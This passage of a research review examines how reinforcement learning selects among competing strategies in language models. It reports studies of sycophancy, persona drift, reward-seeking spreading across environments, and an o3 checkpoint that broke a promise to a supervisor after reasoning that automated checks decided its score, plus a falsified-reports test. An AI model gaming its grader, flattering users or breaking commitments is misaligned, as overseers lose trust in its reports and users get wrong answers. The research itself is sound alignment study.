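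Their next experiment concerned sycophancy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, such as B, which was correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. Each run had 100 updates, and they repeated every condition three times.

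To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the models 512 questions with wrong suggestions, then changed each suggestion to a different wrong answer and checked whether the model's answer changed with it. Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The suggestions had almost no effect on models trained with 10 or 25 per cent correct suggestions, or with none. The changes they calculated from the Price equation were within 0.033 of those they measured.

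The dividing line makes sense if the model could not reliably do the arithmetic. Guessing among four answers is right 25 per cent of the time, so copying a suggestion earns more reward than guessing only if suggestions are right more often than that. If they are right 50 per cent of the time, copying earns twice as much as guessing. The habit then carried over to questions where the suggestion was always wrong. Shard 1 similarly spread from A to B in the two-context example, but here the model could not tell the two situations apart without doing the arithmetic, so it had little opportunity to learn separate habits.

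The researchers also tracked 15 features of the internal activity of a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it trained on word problems. They trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which kept the transmission term at zero. Features that were associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change happened within about five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. A trait can therefore stop spreading while training continues to raise the reward.

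Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened. It cannot forecast a training run by itself, because no one knows ω until after the update. In the two-context example, it would correctly account for shard 1's growth in B during the first 160 updates and its decline afterwards, but at update 100 it could not by itself predict that decline.

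## Whether rival strategies survive training in language models

The equations suggest that an early lead tends to grow when two strategies compete for the same task, and that strategies that earn reward in different contexts can both last. But the equations describe learners with a handful of options, whereas a language model generates each answer word by word using millions or billions of shared parameters. Several research groups have tested language models directly by starting with a model that has more than one way of solving a problem, training it by reinforcement, and counting how often each way appears.

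### One format displaces the others

Developers rarely publish their pretraining text, so it is hard to know what strategies a model had before reinforcement began. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

The researchers first trained the models on general mathematical text and up to three collections of worked problems. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems solved with short computer programs, OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solved with programs laid out differently, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solved in ordinary prose. The researchers could therefore tell from an answer's format which collection the model was imitating. They then used PPO, a policy-gradient method, to train the models on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A correct final answer earned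 a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, whatever the format.

In less than one epoch, or one pass through the training problems, a small model previously trained on all three collections came to answer almost entirely in the TinyGSM format. Its accuracy rose fastest over the same period. The other mixtures also led to a single dominant format, though not always the same one.

The most common format at the start did not always become dominant. One small model was trained on one pass through TinyGSM and four through OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement, it used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62 per cent of its answers and the TinyGSM format for 28 per cent. Within an epoch of reinforcement, it had switched to the TinyGSM format. The two-option formula predicts this switch if TinyGSM answers were more often correct.

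The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model started with similar proportions of the two formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, yet reinforcement led it to use OpenMathInstruct1 almost exclusively. Its accuracy fell near the end of training and finished below the first model's. Reinforcement can increase the share of a common format more than that of a slightly better one while the model still gives other, worse answers, but that doesn't explain why two models that started so similarly came to favor different formats. Perhaps the extra pretraining data made the OpenMathInstruct1 format easier to strengthen in a way that its frequency and accuracy wouldn't show.

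Model size also affected which format won. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same three collections as the first small model, converged on prose, although at the start it had used prose least often and had been more accurate in the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to reach correct answers in prose. In most of the small models' runs, the format that was most accurate at the start won, but the larger model's results suggest that a format's room for improvement also matters.

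As the first small model converged on one format, it got more problems right on a single attempt, but by the end of training it solved slightly fewer when it had 64 attempts at each. When the researchers trained the same model with a stronger penalty for departing from its original policy, it still preferred TinyGSM but kept giving some answers in prose. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same as in the first run, and its success with 64 attempts did not fall.

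GRPO also made the models converge on one format, often after a brief collapse in accuracy. Expert iteration, in which the researchers collected a model's correct answers and trained the original model to imitate them, caused only a mild shift. The researchers think this is because each round restarts from the original model, which would limit how far one format can get ahead of the others.

Reinforcement removed even small variations within the winning format. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first mixed two styles of quotation mark around the notes in its programs, and reinforcement made it settle on one. The quotation style doesn't affect what a program computes, so the winning style may have spread by chance or because it happened to accompany correct answers, as in trait hitchhiking.

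### Sixty runs from one model

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, in 60 separate runs and got 60 somewhat different results. The 2,400 prompts were mostly about the model itself, with questions about its feelings, its welfare and the risks of AI. Each run used the same prompts in the same order but a different random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training.

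After each answer, Zhong sent a further message asking the model to score the answer from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and used that score as the answer's reward. In half the runs, Zhong also told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, Zhong only asked for a grade. Zhong trained the model with GRPO for 600 steps and compared 16 answers to each prompt. The scoring reply earned reward only for naming a valid number, so training did not directly teach the model to give high scores.

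Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. After training, one version wrote about bliss, another wrote as a Party loyalist, and another called itself the Guardian Angel of China. One produced strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as complete and well structured and gave it top marks. Most versions were fairly consistent across 62 new prompts, so each run seems to have ended with one main persona. However, many versions answered "yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims about feelings hard to interpret.

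Because the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts, chance must have played a large part in which persona won. The design probably amplified the effect of chance, because the model scored its own answers. A small shift in its persona could change the scores and push it further in the same direction, whereas an answer key would have stayed the same. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of its design choices separately. It also isn't clear that the final personas were already competing in the original model, since some may have developed during training.

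The outcome does not always depend so much on chance. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes an experiment that rewarded two models for not identifying themselves as language models, without specifying what they should be instead. In most runs, Mistral 7B adopted the persona of the same Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B adopted a wider range of personas, mostly rural, working-class Americans. One explanation is that a single human persona was already much more likely than the others in Mistral, while several were closer in likelihood in Llama. Similarly, in Geodesic's simulations, the winner varied from run to run when the options began equally likely.

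### When losing strategies lowers accuracy

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that reinforcement can eliminate so many strategies that the model stops working. They trained Qwen and Phi models on problems with automatically checked answers. Under GRPO and four variants, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose and then dropped abruptly.

They define a strategy by how its answers respond to training, without reference to any human category. Let Uᵢ be the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of answer i, with a length that reflects how fast it increases. For two answers to the same problem, the product

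Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ

has the same role as K in Nguyen and colleagues' formula, so a positive value means that reinforcing either answer strengthens the other. Answers belong to the same strategy if they strengthen each other in this way and respond almost identically to the reinforcement of any other answer in the sample. This is close to the proposal that researchers should identify shards from the changes that reinforcement makes to a network's parameters.

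The definition matches human categories reasonably well. Huang and colleagues collected correct solutions to problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and had another language model sort them by method. Solutions that used the same method strengthened each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which had weak or negative effects on each other.

Using this definition, Huang and colleagues prove that GRPO and two of its variants will probably concentrate almost all of a model's answers to a given problem on one strategy. The proof assumes that the learning rate and the length of the answers are related in particular ways, and that accuracy has not already collapsed. A companion theorem gives the minimum number of usable strategies a model needs across a whole test. For N problems and an accuracy of P, this minimum grows roughly as N to the power P. On a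 test of 500 problems, raising accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent multiplies the minimum by about 3.5. They conclude that training reduces the number of usable strategies until there are too few to support the accuracy the model has reached.

The concentration theorem applies to each problem separately. It would hold for a model that almost always used algebra on one problem and geometry on the next, so it doesn't imply that one strategy takes over everywhere. The companion theorem also requires that different problems rarely have the same answer. Multiple-choice questions violate this condition, and Huang and colleagues accept that concentration need not cause a collapse on GPQA, a science test with four options per question.

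They also devised a warning signal that is cheap to compute during training. For each answer in a group, they calculate vᵢ, the direction in which reinforcing that answer would move the model's raw output scores. The signal is

|v₁ + … + v_G|² / (|v₁|² + … + |v_G|²),

where G is the number of answers. It is about 1 if the answers pull in unrelated directions and equals G if they all pull the same way. In a GRPO run, the signal passed their alarm level of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy fell. However, a model that had merely begun to repeat itself might also produce answers that pull the same way, so the signal can't show by itself that the model has lost a strategy.

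### Keeping several strategies on purpose

Huang and colleagues' remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, another language model suggests four methods for each problem, without doing any of the calculations, and each suggestion is placed at the start of some of the attempts. During training, a penalty depends on how much more likely the correct answers by each method have become since the start. If a softmax of these increases gives one method 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the penalty pushes the leading method down with a force of 0.45 and each of the others up with a force of 0.15. It has no effect when all four improve equally.

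The table compares the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, under Mesh Learning and under the best of the five ordinary methods. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition.

| Test | Before reinforcement | Best ordinary method | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 13.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.6% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| MATH-500 | 62.5% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
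| GPQA | 13.7% | 45.8% | 47.9% |

The largest gain equals about four more problems solved out of the 30 in the 2026 competition. With 128 attempts at each problem, the model's advantage on the same test grew to 32.6 percentage points. Suggesting methods without the penalty brought little or no improvement, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the methods in balance.

A penalty for departing from the original policy did not prevent collapse in these experiments, although it had kept some prose alive in Zhao and colleagues' model. Huang and colleagues offer a proof that such penalties fail whenever the best strategy's reward is far enough ahead. With the most common penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by

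exp(R / β)

and then rescales the results to add up to one. Here R is the answer's reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose one strategy earns 0.5 more than another and β is 0.1. The odds in its favour grow by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, and the weaker strategy almost disappears.

This calculation gives every answer within a strategy the same reward. But in training on checked answers, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whichever strategy produced it, so the probabilities of all correct answers to a problem should grow by the same factor. Suppose a model uses programs for 60 per cent of its attempts at a problem and gets half of them right, and uses prose for the other 40 per cent and gets a quarter right. Correct programs then make up 30 per cent of all attempts and correct prose 10 per cent. If training removes only the wrong answers, programs will make up 75 per cent of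 attempts and prose 25 per cent, so prose becomes less common but survives. Whether prose survives in practice depends on whether the network can learn to write it better or can only use it less often.

### Different strategies for different problems

In *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), reinforcement preserved two strategies and taught the model when to use each. The problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, which wraps around after 10 as a clock does after 12. Each problem replaces the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model can't simply rely on the arithmetic it already knows.

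In an evaluation problem, the model receives a starting number and a list of operations, and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it receives the operations and the result and must find the starting number. The model can solve either kind of problem by reasoning forward, applying the operations in order, or backward, undoing them from the end. Forward reasoning suits evaluation, but using it for inversion means carrying an unknown through every operation and solving an equation at the end, so backward reasoning suits inversion better.

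The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another small model, to imitate worked solutions to problems with two to five operations. They trained one version on forward reasoning only, one on backward reasoning only, and one on both, with the direction chosen at random for each problem. They then trained each version with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations, and repeated the whole procedure three times. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems before and after reinforcement.

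| Reasoning in the worked solutions | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before | Inversion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The versions with one method improved, if at all, only on the problems that method suited. The version with both methods had been using them at random. Within about 40 updates, it was using forward reasoning for evaluation problems and backward reasoning for inversion problems, though the worked solutions had not linked either method to a type of problem.

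Krishnamurthy and colleagues then changed the mix of problems used for reinforcement. With equal numbers of evaluation and inversion problems, half of the model's answers used forward reasoning. When evaluation problems made up 75 or 90 per cent of the mix, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all three cases. The model still used backward reasoning on the inversion problems, so forward reasoning was dominant only in frequency, like the work shard of the woman who spends sixty hours a week at the office. Counting methods without separating the two kinds of problem could wrongly suggest that forward reasoning was taking over.

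In the most uneven mix, a model that always reasoned forward would have solved about 90 per cent of the problems, judging by the accuracy of the forward-only version. Using both methods raised accuracy by only about six points. The incentive to keep backward reasoning was therefore small, but training still preserved both methods.

These problems are easy to tell apart by their wording, since one kind requires finding the result and the other an unknown x. A model would have more trouble matching strategies to problems if the differences were subtle. The learning rate may also matter. When the researchers raised it fivefold, the version that could use both methods ended with an average reward of 51 to 54 per cent in three of four settings, instead of 96 to 98 per cent. Using a single method on an even mix of the two kinds of problem would give about the same reward. The model may have settled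 on one method before it learned to tell the problems apart, but the reward alone doesn't rule out a more general failure of training.

### Why one format won and both methods survived

The rival formats in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were alternative ways to solve the same problems. GSM8K consists entirely of school word problems, and a model that writes reliable programs for one of them can probably do so for most of the others. Switching between formats would then have brought little extra reward. By contrast, forward and backward reasoning were each needed for a separate group of problems, so a model that abandoned either would have failed on that group.

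Both results fit the concentration theorem and the two-context example, in which a strategy can take over one context without removing its rival from the other. For almost every problem, Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had a single preferred method after reinforcement. Both methods survived only because the preferred one differed from problem to problem. The problems have just 11 possible answers, so the companion theorem does not apply, and it is unsurprising that accuracy stayed high.

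Barzdukas and colleagues' Alice and Bob also had different questions, but reinforcement on Alice's questions alone removed Bob from his own questions too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by contrast, kept rewarding correct answers to inversion problems, even when these made up only a tenth of the training mix. A separate context therefore seems to protect a strategy only while training still includes that context.

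Each of Zhong's runs may have settled on one persona because a persona is useful in almost any conversation. A shard that is just as widely useful would compete with its rivals in most contexts and could displace them all. A shard for juice or toys applies in fewer contexts, so it should be easier to keep. But the experiments also differ in their models, training methods and learning rates, and none varied only the overlap between the problems that rival strategies could solve. This explanation is therefore plausible but has not been tested directly. If it is right, prose should have survived alongside TinyGSM had Zhao and colleagues mixed in problems that prose can solve and programs cannot.

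### Rivals that return or appear late

A strategy that dominates at one checkpoint may not stay dominant. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tracked the probabilities of individual chess moves through training. They pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with GRPO on puzzles. A model earned reward only if it found every move of the solution. The researchers estimated the probability of every legal move in each position by sampling 128 lines of reasoning.

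On easy puzzles, reinforcement mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard ones, it also raised some correct moves from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three. These positions did not appear in training, so the model must have learned something from other puzzles that made the correct moves more likely. But on many hard puzzles, the correct move stayed out of the top three while the model's top-ranked wrong move became more likely.

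Shen and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement merely exaggerates existing preferences. If it did, raising every original probability to the same power and rescaling would reproduce the trained policy. This rule fitted only moderately well, and the best power varied considerably between positions. A strategy's initial share therefore predicts only imperfectly what happens to it in training, even within one model. But each puzzle has only one correct move, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to two equally good moves.

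A new rival can also develop out of the strategy it replaces. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on an artificial language in which fixed rules replace one string of letters with another, such as "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for shortening a long string to the right single letter. On the harder problems, the limit on answer length left too little room to apply the rules one at a time.

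The original model solved only 17.5 per cent of 80 hard problems, and none of the hardest 32, even with 1,024 attempts at each. In training, it first got better at applying single rules, and after 4,000 updates single-rule steps were firmly dominant. After about 5,000 updates it began to combine rules. For instance, it shortened "bae" directly to "a" instead of first turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". By about 12,500 updates these shortcuts were more common than single-rule steps, and by the end of training most of the shortcuts the model used were ones it had discovered earlier.

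Many attempted shortcuts were invalid, and the training method affected how long they lasted. GRPO strengthens a feature in proportion to how much more often it appears in successful attempts than in failed ones at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success (25 per cent) and six failures (50 per cent), GRPO weakens that step. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that trains the model to copy its successful attempts in full. That method would also train the model to copy the invalid step in the one success, and its share of invalid shortcuts stayed high throughout training. Whether a useless strategy survives can therefore depend on the learning rule, even when the rewards are the same.

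### Erased or dormant

Almost all of these measurements record what a model does when it is not told which strategy to use, so they show only that a strategy has become rare. If a model uses a strategy once in 1,000 answers, that strategy will be absent from 94 per cent of samples of 64 answers and about 36 per cent of samples of 1,024.

There are reasons to expect many losing strategies to be dormant. Under the softmax rule, reinforcement suppresses an option less as the option becomes rarer, so it has little further effect on a strategy the model hardly ever tries. The chess results also show that moves with a probability below 5 per cent can later become more likely, although reinforcement had not suppressed those moves, which were rare before it began. A new strategy may also depend on an old one. A model that shortens "bae" to "a" in one step might still carry out something like the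 two original steps internally, or it might have memorised the shortcut and no longer need them.

But nothing protects a dormant strategy from changes made for other reasons. Its circuits share parameters with the strategies that replaced it, so thousands of updates that improve those strategies could gradually damage it. Unlike the direct pressure against the strategy, this damage would not fade as the strategy became rarer.

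The best evidence of real loss comes from Huang and colleagues, who used prompts to probe their models for different strategies and found that these became harder to elicit as training went on. This counts against the idea that the models had merely stopped using methods they no longer needed but could still use on request. However, the models were also heading toward a general collapse in accuracy. A model that has begun to make basic mistakes will fail at any method it is asked to use, so part of the apparent loss of strategies may be a loss of general competence.

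A healthy model with one dominant format would be a better subject. Researchers could give Zhao and colleagues' small model the opening line of a prose solution and let it finish. If it did so as accurately as before reinforcement, its prose strategy was dormant. If it failed, they could briefly train it on prose solutions, alongside a similar model that had never read any. The first model should learn faster if it had kept part of the strategy.

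## Whether a reinforced behaviour spreads into other contexts

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model kept both forward and backward reasoning because each method solved problems that the other could not. A disposition that earns reward on every kind of problem could disrupt this kind of coexistence. During training, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's answers. Working out which answers the grader will score highly can help with mathematics, programming and conversation, so a model that learns to do this in one context may begin to do it in others. Much of the research on how dispositions spread therefore concerns reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader will reward.

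A disposition can spread without displacing anything. A waiter who learns to smile for tips may start smiling at home too, while still loving his family as much as ever. But if he becomes kind at home only when he expects something in return, the habit from work has displaced his affection. The two cases might look the same on an ordinary evening, but they would differ when he had nothing to gain from kindness.

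### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives a general argument for why some dispositions spread. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions and may be active only in some contexts. These patterns are much the same as shards. One example, taken from Turner, is a pattern that makes a robot grab trash when trash appears near the centre of its view. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it.

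Influence here includes both strength and breadth. A pattern is highly influential if it changes the probabilities of actions a good deal, and does so in many contexts. Mallen suggests measuring this by removing the pattern from the network and calculating how far the action probabilities move. For a single context, the measure is

KL = Σ q·ln(q / p),

where p is the probability of each action with the pattern in place and q its probability without it. Suppose a pattern raises a model's chance of cheating on coding tasks from 10 to 50 per cent and has no effect in conversation. Its influence is then about 0.37 in coding and zero in conversation. Mallen offers the formula only as an illustration, since removing part of a network doesn't always correspond to removing anything meaningful.

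To predict which patterns gain influence, Mallen traces what leads to reward. In the main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that rates answers. An agent motivated to write correct code gets less than the maximum reward, because some test cases contain errors and correct code fails them. An agent motivated to get reward would write code that passes those tests too.

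Other motives could earn just as much reward. An AI with a long-term goal of its own might seek high reward to keep its influence after training. A "kludge", Mallen's term for a combination of narrower motives, could also earn as much if the motives were weighted correctly. The coding agent might have one motive to pass tests, including faulty ones, and another to score well with the reward model. These motives would be coexisting shards.

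Mallen expects training to work against kludges made up of many narrow motives, because the AI will eventually meet a task that none of them suits, even though it knows what would earn reward. Reinforcement on that task then strengthens whichever general motive led it to act on that knowledge. Similarly, each text teaches a language model something about that text and something about language in general, and the general lessons build up because so many texts repeat them.

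This argument works only if training keeps presenting new kinds of incentive. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a separate motive for each may be enough. Narrow habits also let the AI spend less time reasoning about its grader, although a single general motive may take fewer parameters to store.

A motive could also be displaced without being penalised. An AI that pursues reward only as a means to some other goal may never need to act on that goal during training. Mallen thinks the unused goal could atrophy until only the pursuit of reward remained. In the same way, the waiter would lose his affection for his family through lack of practice.

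Mallen does not expect training to find the most rewarded motives in every case. Current models often finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. A model penalised a few times for a trick early on might never try a subtler version. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the behavioral selection model's most important omission is how an AI's own reflection and deliberation affect its motives. That model therefore doesn't cover a health shard that plans a route past the candy shop.

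### How variety could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) expresses part of this argument in equations. It divides a model's attempts at a task into reward-seeking attempts, in which the model reasons about getting reward and acts accordingly, and local attempts, in which it uses methods suited to that environment (the type of training task). Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, and let s and l be the average rewards of reward-seeking and local attempts, respectively.

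As in the two-option formula, reinforcement raises p as long as s is greater than l, which the post calls a positive skill gap, but p rises slowly while it is small. Both s and l also change, because the model gets better at whatever it practises. How fast each improves depends on how often the model uses that approach and on the approach's "learnability", a constant for how easy the skill is to learn. Local methods can therefore start out worse and still catch up while reward-seeking is rare.

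In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts with an advantage over local methods and they don't improve too quickly. It can also become dominant from an equal start if the model gets better at it fast enough. Adding environments matters because some behaviours transfer better than others. Reasoning about the grader in one environment may make the same reasoning more likely in another, whereas a trick for winning at chess is little help in writing an essay.

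For simplicity, suppose reward-seeking attempts earn a constant 0.5 on average, attempts using local methods start at 0.2 and improve with practice, and the learning rates are equal. In one environment, an initial 1 per cent chance of reward-seeking rises only to about 1.01 per cent by the time local methods catch up. Now suppose there are many such environments, and any increase in reward-seeking carries over fully to all of them while local skills carry over to none. The table shows how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts before local methods catch up.

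| Initial share of reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 893 |
| 0.01% | 8,895 |

When reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it needs about ten times as many environments to take over. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same kind of relationship, roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Making reward-seeking rare before reinforcement begins may therefore prevent it from taking over when training uses few environments, but not when it uses a sufficiently large variety of them.

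These numbers depend heavily on the assumption about local skills. If 1 per cent of each improvement in a local skill carried over to every other environment, a model that began with 1 per cent reward-seeking would need about 1,000 environments instead of 91. If 5 per cent carried over, no number would be enough. *Physics of RL* also covers the case where the model gets better at reward-seeking. According to the post, when that improvement transfers very well, a large enough number of environments should favour reward-seeking in most cases.

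The post then makes the environments differ, with more transfer between similar ones. Greater variety still favoured reward-seeking in these simulations, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

Every attempt in this model is either reward-seeking or local, so one approach can become more common only if the other becomes less common. The equations make the local methods rarer but no less effective, so a model that had moved entirely to reward-seeking would still have all its local skills. In a real network, which reuses its parameters, those skills might decay.

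Each new environment in *Physics of RL* also adds more training. Variety might help a general strategy even without the extra training. Suppose a developer divides 100,000 attempts evenly among the environments. Local methods in each environment get at most 10,000 attempts of practice if there are 10 environments, but at most 100 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can be practised in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

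### Objections to the toy model

*Physics of RL* describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic. It assumes that effects from different environments add together, that training covers every environment at once and continues until nothing more changes, and that getting better at a task by local methods doesn't help reward-seeking attempts at the same task. But a model that has learned to program can also use that ability to please a grader. Dropping this last assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win.

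One commenter wanted the model to account for the capacity each skill uses. If reward-seeking works everywhere, a network could save capacity by learning it once, and might converge on it even if it was rare at first. But if reward-seeking needs the local skills to work, it uses extra capacity and adds little, and that capacity would be better used for the local skills.

Another commenter doubted that reward-seeking is always easier to improve. Thinking about the grader may help a model discover good strategies and apply them elsewhere, but a narrower motive might bring the best strategy to mind sooner. Someone who cares about chess, for example, probably notices better moves than someone who only wants the prize money.

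Even if varied training environments favour general dispositions over local ones, the general disposition that gains most need not be reward-seeking. As a reader pointed out, arithmetic also works across many environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. Neither is reasoning carefully or trying to understand what a user wants. Where the grader rewards what users want, sincere concern for users could earn as much reward as reward-seeking does.

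The commenter and the post's author also discussed what counts as reward-seeking. The commenter imagined an AI that is rewarded based on a person's heart rate, sleep and step count. It might seize control of its own reward signal, or it might force the person to exercise forever. Both would earn high reward, but only the first treats the reward process as something to manipulate. The post's author replied that the model concerns any reasoning about how grading works and how to satisfy it, whether the result is good or bad. If this covers several dispositions that transfer differently, a single number for the transfer of reward-seeking could be misleading.

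It is also not obvious which contexts a learner will treat as similar. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* rewarded agents for reaching objects such as red crosses, using more than 100 training sequences, and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It identifies salient features as a driving influence on how the agents' goals generalised. A disposition might therefore spread between two tasks that share a conspicuous feature, even if a person would consider the tasks quite different.

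*Physics of RL* expresses doubt that existing training runs could test any of this, because too much varies at once. It proposes using small language models in which researchers can set or measure the skill gap, the learnabilities and the transfer. They would train the models on one environment at a time, then on groups, and check whether reward-seeking needs a smaller head start as the group grows.

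### Predicting the spread of a trait in real models

Apollo Research and its co-authors developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly verbal, and the framework is meant to give researchers a shared way to compare and test them. Apollo and its co-authors checked it on language models in several reinforcement pipelines.

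*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests whether measurements taken before reinforcement can predict how a language model's behaviour will change. The researchers began with a checkpoint that had learned only from examples. They measured how common each behaviour was and how much better than average the answers containing it scored, then put both measurements into a replicator equation with a single learning constant fitted to one run. The equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions, more accurately than the initial frequency alone did.

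This supports the basic claim of behavioral selection, that a trait's advantage in reward helps determine how common it becomes. It is weaker evidence about whether the trait spreads to new contexts. If a misbehaviour rises from 5 to 10 per cent of all answers, it may have reached new contexts, or it may have become twice as common in the old ones. Other traits may have declined as it rose, but they need not have, because one answer can show several traits, such as boastfulness and carelessness.

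### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Trying to please a grader and trying to do the task as intended lead a model to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing models' beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. One copy's documents described graders who prefer a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python and users who prefer a longer way. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

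If a model follows its grader, the two copies will write different code. Let R₁ be how often the compact style appears when the grader prefers it, and R₂ how often it appears when the user prefers it. The researchers' measure is

ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive result means the model agrees with the grader. The scale keeps a real effect visible even when a style is already very common or very rare.

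The researchers set two authorities against each other because an earlier version with one authority had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required the compact style. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. Its behaviour changed in response to beliefs about the law, even though it aimed to please the leadership.

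To test the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please graders, users or the company's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had been trained to please. When the user was the rival authority, the two copies of the grader-pleasing version differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used the compact style. The method was less reliable on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the researchers think their training did not fully overcome this.

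They then examined four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a run that trained it for capability without any safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions per pair. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. The checkpoints' choices changed much less in conflicts between users, leadership and European law.

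Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. Some copies had read that graders reward completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others had read the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

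| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the log-odds scale, the difference grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. In a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the difference was also small early in training and large later.

At the early checkpoint, the model broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before reading any, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The individual percentages therefore do not estimate how often o3 would lie in ordinary use. Comparing the copies is more informative, since each had read about honesty. Højmark and colleagues also examined whether later checkpoints absorb documents better or reason for longer, and concluded that neither explains the rise.

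### Whether grader-following displaced other motives

The late checkpoint kept a promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Honest behaviour had therefore survived reinforcement, but reinforcement had made it depend much more on what the grader rewarded than on what the leadership wanted.

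In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure. It considered whether its honesty was being tested, decided that automatic checks on its code would determine the score, and broke its promise despite the leadership's wishes.

It is harder to tell what happened to the model's concern for users. The gap between users and leadership stayed small throughout training, but it would be small whether the model cared about both equally or about neither. The small gap therefore doesn't show that reinforcement added grader-following and left everything else alone. Distinguishing the two cases would require testing how far the model follows a user's wishes when it believes that no grader will score the result.

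Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that reward-seeking may depend on context. In ordinary chat, a model might rely on habits that please users, and reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its training. They chose coding because they expected reward-seeking to be strongest there. Their honesty results led them to suspect a more general change, but the experiments do not show how far it extends into conversation.

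Models also reason openly about grading. An OpenAI study by Bronson Schoen and Evgenia Nitishinskaya, which Højmark and colleagues cite, found that this reasoning became more common over the same o3 run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call the wider habit of thinking about training and oversight "metagaming". They also found that the reasoning often doesn't match what the model then does, so models that reason more about graders don't necessarily obey them more to the same degree.

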